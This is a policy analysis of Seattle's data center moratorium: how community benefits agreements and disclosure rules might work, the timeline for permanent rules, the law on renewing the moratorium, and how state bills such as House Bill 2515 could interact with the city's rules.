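Developers sometimes accept voluntary terms to win public support. World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* describes what may be the first public community benefits agreement for a data center project, in Lancaster, Pennsylvania. Three developers agreed to provide $20 million for sustainability and the local economy, use only clean energy, and follow limits on water use and noise. The city is responsible for enforcing the agreement.

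AI Now Institute's *Considerations for Community Benefits Agreements* argues that these agreements are much weaker than laws because they cover only one project and a few residents may trade away protections that others wanted to keep. This is a strong argument against leaving noise or pollution limits to negotiation, but a weaker one against negotiating district energy terms, which depend on which buildings are nearby. The World Resources Institute suggests a local ordinance like Detroit's, which sets a standard framework so that each neighborhood doesn't have to organize from scratch.

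Enforcement is uncertain even when the terms are good. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide for local governments, describes the enforcement provisions in most agreements and ordinances as theoretical so far. Seattle could make its terms easier to enforce by specifying penalties and requiring operators to pay for inspections.

### What data centers would disclose

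OSE is to consider requiring verified public reports on emissions, water and energy, which would provide information that is often missing. Water utilities and environmental advocates told the Federation of American Scientists that they lacked standardized reports for individual facilities, which made it hard to compare actual use with what a developer had promised. Signed agreements do not always help, because terms on energy, water and cost-sharing may be redacted, as Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* describes.

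Companies often report only greenhouse gas emissions, which are a poor guide to local health effects. Across the 14 US grid regions, Han and colleagues found only a weak to moderate correlation between the carbon emissions from using more electricity and the health damage. A Seattle data center running mostly on hydropower could report very low carbon emissions while its generators polluted the block around it. Reports should therefore define emissions to include nitrogen oxides and fine particles from on-site equipment, and should state how long each generator ran and why.

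Annual totals would also hide the worst hours. A resident would learn more from the noise level on a summer night, or the number of generators running at once during a test. Existing data centers might not have to report any of this if the city required it only in new permits. A general law or a condition of utility service could cover more of them.

Web and news searches in early December 2026, about eight weeks before the deadline, found no draft of the framework and no public record of OSE's consultations. Work may be under way, since a team from several departments was already carrying out the moratorium's other assignments in June. The people living beside the region's largest cluster of data centers are in Tukwila and cannot vote in Seattle elections, but OSE could consult them too, because the work plan does not limit "neighborhood groups" to those in Seattle.

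## How the findings are to become permanent rules

The City Council will decide whether any of the departments' findings become law, and it has not promised to follow them. The work plan describes Council action by March 2027 only as "anticipated". Neither the ordinance nor the plan requires councilmembers to adopt a proposal, vote on it or explain why they rejected it. The ordinance's findings refer to "mitigation measures and community benefit policies, if any", so the Council could require none. Resolution 32204 is a statement of what the Council wants, and the state law on moratoriums requires a work plan but no particular result.

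The evidence still has some legal weight. If a developer challenges the final rules, the city will have to defend them as reasonable, and the departments' reports are the obvious evidence to use. The challenge would be easier to win if the Council had ignored its own study.

### From a report to a law

The permanent rules will probably be several laws. City Light's charges for new data centers have been in force since July. Water rates can go through the Council in the same way, without the extra steps that state and city law require for zoning. SDCI's proposal has to go through all of them:

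1. SDCI finishes its analysis and drafts the bill.
2. The department reviews the bill's environmental effects under SEPA and publishes its decision.
3. The city notifies the state Department of Commerce, normally at least 60 days before the Council adopts the law.
4. The mayor sends the bill to the Council, which assigns it to a committee, most likely the land use committee that handled the moratorium.
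5. The Council holds a public hearing, a step it waived when it passed the moratorium as an emergency.
6. The committee amends the bill and makes a recommendation, and the full Council votes. An ordinary ordinance needs five of the nine votes.
7. The mayor has ten days to sign or veto it. Six councilmembers can override a veto.
8. The law takes effect 30 days after the mayor signs it.

The third step makes a March vote difficult. If SDCI sent its bill to the Department of Commerce on January 29, the last working day of the month, the 60 days would end on March 30. The city can ask for a faster review, and would need one to vote in March if SDCI were even a week late.

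If councilmembers moved parts of the community benefits framework into the zoning bill after public comment closed, they would generally have to allow another round.

Over the summer the Council ended appeals to the city's hearing examiner over updates to the Comprehensive Plan, Seattle's long-range plan for growth (Packer, 2026, *Lin Proposes 'Orca Appeal' Carve-Out in Hopes of Resolving Growth Plan Challenges*). If the final law also covers zoning, as the May bill did, opponents of the data center rules will be able to appeal only after the Council has voted, to the state's Growth Management Hearings Board. The rules would normally stay in force while the board considered the case.

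Such disputes can last a long time. Packer reported in November that two appeals against the growth plan had been active since 2025, and that Councilmember Lin was preparing a bill to let them continue at the city level, in the hope of settling them.

### Ten weeks between the vote and the expiry

A Council vote on March 31 would leave 72 days before the moratorium runs out. Some of that time is already spoken for:

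| Date (2027) | Event |
|---|---|
| January 11 | The state legislature convenes |
| January | SDCI's analysis and draft law are due |
| February 1 | OSE's framework is due |
| March | The Council expects to act |
| Late April | The legislature adjourns |
| About May 1 | Last safe date for an ordinary Council vote |
| About June 11 | The moratorium expires |
| Late July | Most new state laws take effect |

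The May date leaves up to ten days for the mayor to sign the law and another 30 for it to take effect by June 11. An emergency ordinance could pass as late as June, but it would need seven votes.

If no permanent rules are ready, the moratorium ends automatically. Even a gap of a few days could matter for decades, because developers could file for large data centers and vest under the existing zoning rules, as Digital Realty did just before the moratorium.

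The city would keep some protection. The Council set an end date for the moratorium but not for the definition of a data center it added to the municipal code, and SDCI would still require applicants to state their electrical capacity. Developers would still face City Light's charges, its queue for power, and environmental review. But the city would have no zoning rules written for large data centers, and few rules would use the new definition.

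### Renewing the moratorium

The Seattle City Council could avoid a gap by renewing the moratorium, and it may do so more than once. Its June 9 announcement mentioned "an additional six months, if necessary", which sounds like a single extension, but the ordinance is the law and allows "one or more six-month periods". Washington State Legislature's *RCW 36.70A.390 Moratoria, interim zoning controls* (2023), the statute behind the ordinance, has the same wording and sets no maximum. MRSC's guide for local governments also refers to renewals in the plural. One renewal would extend the halt to about December 2027, and a second to about June 2028.

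A council can start a moratorium immediately and hold its hearing later, but it must hold a hearing and make findings of fact before renewing one. Seattle would need to schedule a renewal hearing for April or early May if it wanted to pass an ordinary ordinance in time.

The statute does not require the findings to show that the study is making progress. The Council could presumably cite the same concerns about power, water and noise that it listed in 2026. More persuasive findings would identify the unfinished work, explain why it is late and set a date for completing it.

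Washington has a firmer limit for moratoriums on shoreline development. In 2007 the state Supreme Court struck down one that Bainbridge Island had repeatedly extended to block new private docks, although the justices disagreed about the reason. Two years later, state lawmakers authorized shoreline moratoriums but limited them to six months plus two six-month renewals, or 18 months in total (Washington State Legislature, 2009). Seattle's data center moratorium would reach 18 months with its first renewal and could legally continue beyond that.

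Courts could still object to a very long series of renewals. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the US Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation, but it wrote that moratoriums longer than a year might deserve "special skepticism". Seattle would be in a strong position after one renewal if a bill were nearly finished, but in a weaker one after several renewals with no bill.

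### What the Council could adopt

In July, KIRO 7 described the choice as renewing the moratorium, adopting permanent regulations or prohibiting new AI data centers altogether. A ban limited to AI would require a new legal definition, because the current one does not depend on what the computers do. The regulations could also take several forms, which the Council can combine:

| Outcome | Findings that would support it | Main legal limit |
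|---|---|---|
| Zoning limits | Noise, heat or grid strain that depends on location | Hearing and environmental review; little effect on vested projects |
| Utility conditions | Costs that current charges do not recover | Different rates need a reasonable basis, such as cost |
| Benefit requirements | A measurable harm from the project itself | The demand must match the harm |
| Renewal | Specific work that is unfinished but close to completion | Hearing and findings every six months |
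| Permanent ban | Serious harm that conditions could not fix | Must not conflict with state law |

The Council would find a ban hardest to justify on electricity grounds. If City Light's policy works as intended, a new data center waits until the utility has power for it and then pays what that power costs. Anyone who wants a ban to protect household bills would need to explain why those rules would fail. The policy does have gaps, since a data center could close early or leave other customers paying for extra power in a drought. But the Council could fix those gaps with longer contracts and exit fees instead of a ban.

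A stronger argument for a ban would rest on local effects that money cannot remove. SDCI might find, for example, that every site with enough power is too close to homes for a large set of diesel generators. A careful councilmember should want evidence like this, but a court would probably require less, because cities have broad power to exclude a land use if they have a rational reason, and an owner who cannot build a data center can usually build something else.

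A Washington statute also limits the community benefits the city can seek from developers. It generally bars cities from charging a developer for anything not reasonably necessary as a direct result of the project. Voluntary agreements are an exception, but the city must use the money to offset a direct impact of the project, normally within five years. A payment for sound barriers would easily meet that requirement. A payment for daycare might be hard to defend, even if the developer had agreed to it, unless the study showed that the data center increased the need for daycare.

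### How other pauses have ended

There is not yet evidence from neighboring cities on whether studies like Seattle's change the result. Federal Way passed a one-year moratorium on July 7, 2026, which ends about a month after Seattle's. Josie reported that Federal Way staff will study data centers and recommend rules for them, because the city's code has none.

Federal Way handled the timing better than Seattle. Council President Susan Honda added the moratorium to the agenda of an evening meeting, and the council passed it at that meeting, so developers had no chance to file first. Federal Way also had less at stake, since Honda said the city had received no applications or expressions of interest.

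An older case, now concluded, comes from Plattsburgh, New York, a small city with its own electric utility and a fixed allotment of cheap hydropower. It attracted cryptocurrency miners, who, like data centers, use buildings full of computers. When demand exceeded the allotment in winter, the city had to buy expensive power on the market, and residents' bills rose. In March 2018 the city imposed an 18-month halt on new commercial mining. It lifted the halt early, in 2019, after adopting rules on heat and noise and a charge that made miners pay for the extra power.

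The pause seems to have given Plattsburgh time to write rules for a problem it already understood, and the rules closely matched the original complaint. Seattle's experience with electricity has been similar so far, since City Light had its large-load policy ready months before the Council ordered the study. The studies of water, siting and health could affect the final rules more, because no department had a finished policy on those subjects when the moratorium began.

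### Whether the Council has already decided

Councilmembers have given critics good reason to suspect that the outcome is settled. Juarez had said she would stop data center development entirely if she could. In announcing the June vote, the Seattle City Council wrote that the two measures "will help prevent the siting of large data centers in Seattle", even though the study is meant to examine whether and how to allow them. None of the three options reported in July would restore the old rules.

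The sponsors replied that the pause comes before a decision. In the same announcement, Hollingsworth said the pause let the city "understand the impacts before we make permanent decisions". Lin spoke of "developing appropriate safeguards" for very large AI data centers.

The general direction looks settled. The Council voted 9–0 for the moratorium after receiving tens of thousands of emails, so it is very unlikely to conclude that large data centers need no special rules. It has yet to decide the size threshold, the zones, how to treat co-location, and whether to impose strict conditions or a ban. These details would determine whether a 30 MW facility could ever open in the city, so a study that affected only them would still be worth doing. One way to judge the Council's openness will be to check whether the final law differs from what the sponsors wanted in April, and whether the sponsors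 can point to evidence for the changes.

Other critics see the study as a way to delay a decision or look busy. The Seattle Times piece argues that the moratorium "only signals political purity". From the opposite side, Krieg wrote that city leaders enjoyed national praise while two large projects slipped through.

The criticism that the city is merely delaying is not yet convincing. The Council adopted City Light's policy five weeks after the moratorium, and SDCI's deadline had not arrived by early December. The criticism would become more plausible if SPU's overdue or unpublished water report never appeared, or if the Council renewed the moratorium in 2027 without a draft law.

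### House Bill 2515 and the governor's plan

State lawmakers may act before Seattle does. Their last attempt began in early 2025, when Governor Ferguson created a workgroup on data centers. Its preliminary report led to House Bill 2515, which Representative Beth Doglio introduced in January 2026. The House passed it 51–41, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Washington Legislature Punts Comprehensive Data Center Legislation to Next Year* (2026).

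Route Fifty's *It's lights out for Washington legislature's effort to regulate data centers* (2026) reported that an amendment to the bill had removed a state fee projected to raise more than $30 million a year, partly to help low-income families weatherize their homes. Senator Manka Dhingra had prepared a version that also dropped a requirement for data centers to develop their own renewable power. That version never got a vote, and the bill died in the Senate's budget committee at a deadline on March 2.

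Technology companies had argued that the bill would add costs and expose trade secrets. They also objected to rules on cutting power use when demand is high, saying that hospitals and 911 centers rely on data centers. Doglio responded that when states ask big technology companies to be accountable for their promises, "their commitment evaporates".

On November 30, Ferguson announced a second attempt with Doglio and Senator Victoria Hunt (Washington Governor's Office, *Governor Ferguson announces plan to end data center tax breaks*, 2026). According to Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*, the plan would require operators to disclose their energy and water use. It would also include cost protection, water standards and a ban on nondisclosure agreements.

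In *Washington state sets its sights on data centers*, Santos (2026) reports that Doglio told Axios the new bill would go further than House Bill 2515, especially on reporting and transparency. Ferguson said, "It's getting done this year." The Data Center Coalition, which includes Microsoft and Amazon and also opposed House Bill 2515, warned that ending the last tax break could make it harder for the state to attract investment. Public opinion may give the sponsors an advantage they lacked in March, because dozens of communities around the country approved limits on data centers in the November elections.

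Others want the state to halt construction temporarily. In October the environmental group Columbia Riverkeeper asked supporters to back a three-year statewide moratorium (McNealy (2026), in *Take Action*). Local television station KIRO 7 covered the campaign in *Washington groups seek three-year moratorium on new data centers* (2026). By December more than 100 organizations had joined the coalition calling for a pause, according to Ford (2026), in *More regulation, end tax breaks*.

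### How a state law could change Seattle's rules

The 2027 bill was still unfinished in early December, but the Senate's amendments to House Bill 2515 give an idea of how a state law might fit with Seattle's. A committee version from Shewmake (2026), a state senator, would have applied to city-owned utilities as well as private ones:

| | City Light's policy, as summarized | Senate committee version |
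|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10 MVA of new or expanded service | 20 MW of contracted demand |
| Contract length | Life of the contract, no minimum given | At least 10 years |
| Collateral and exit fees | None mentioned | Required |
| Cutting demand | Required, amount not given | At least 2 percent of contracted demand |

A utility could have left out a required element if it explained in writing why the element was unnecessary. In Seattle, that explanation would have gone to the City Council. A law like this would fill some of the gaps in City Light's policy, particularly by addressing the risk that a data center leaves before the utility has paid for its power. It would do little for reliability, since a 100 MW data center would have to offset only 2 MW. But that version did specify that cutting demand must not increase the use of diesel generators, a problem Seattle has yet to address.

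Shewmake's version would also have given the city better evidence. Owners would have had to publish three years of projected energy and water use by the time they applied for a local permit, and then report daily water use and air pollution to the state every year. SPU and SDCI could use such figures to check what developers told them.

Under Washington's constitution, cities can make their own rules as long as these do not conflict with state law. Lawmakers can avoid disputes by stating which local powers remain. Shewmake's version included a clause that kept its section on electric rates from limiting utilities' existing powers, so City Light could probably have kept its lower threshold of 10 MVA. That clause did not cover zoning. In 2026, Florida lawmakers specified that local governments keep their authority over planning and land development for large electricity users, according to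 ION Analytics' *DWM Data Center Legislative Tracker* (2026). Seattle's lobbyists could ask for a similar clause.

The main danger for the city would be a state law requiring it to allow any data center that meets state standards. Such a law could invalidate a local ban or a strict spacing rule. The policies Ferguson described deal with power, water, taxes and disclosure, so they would more likely add to Seattle's zoning than replace it.

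Under a statewide moratorium, nobody could build large data centers in Seattle until it ended, even if the city decided to allow some. The state might also be able to stop the two large Seattle projects not covered by the city's moratorium, because the vesting rules that protect them are largely state law, which the legislature can change.

Timing is the Council's best reason to renew the moratorium once. The Council will not know the final text of a state bill until about late April, and most state laws passed in the session will take effect in late July, six weeks after Seattle's moratorium expires. The Council could avoid a gap in June by passing its own rules in March and amending them later if they conflict with state law, but developers and SDCI might then have to learn two sets of rules in one year. Extending the moratorium to December would allow time to match the city's rules to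 state law, but nobody could apply to build a large data center in the city for another six months.
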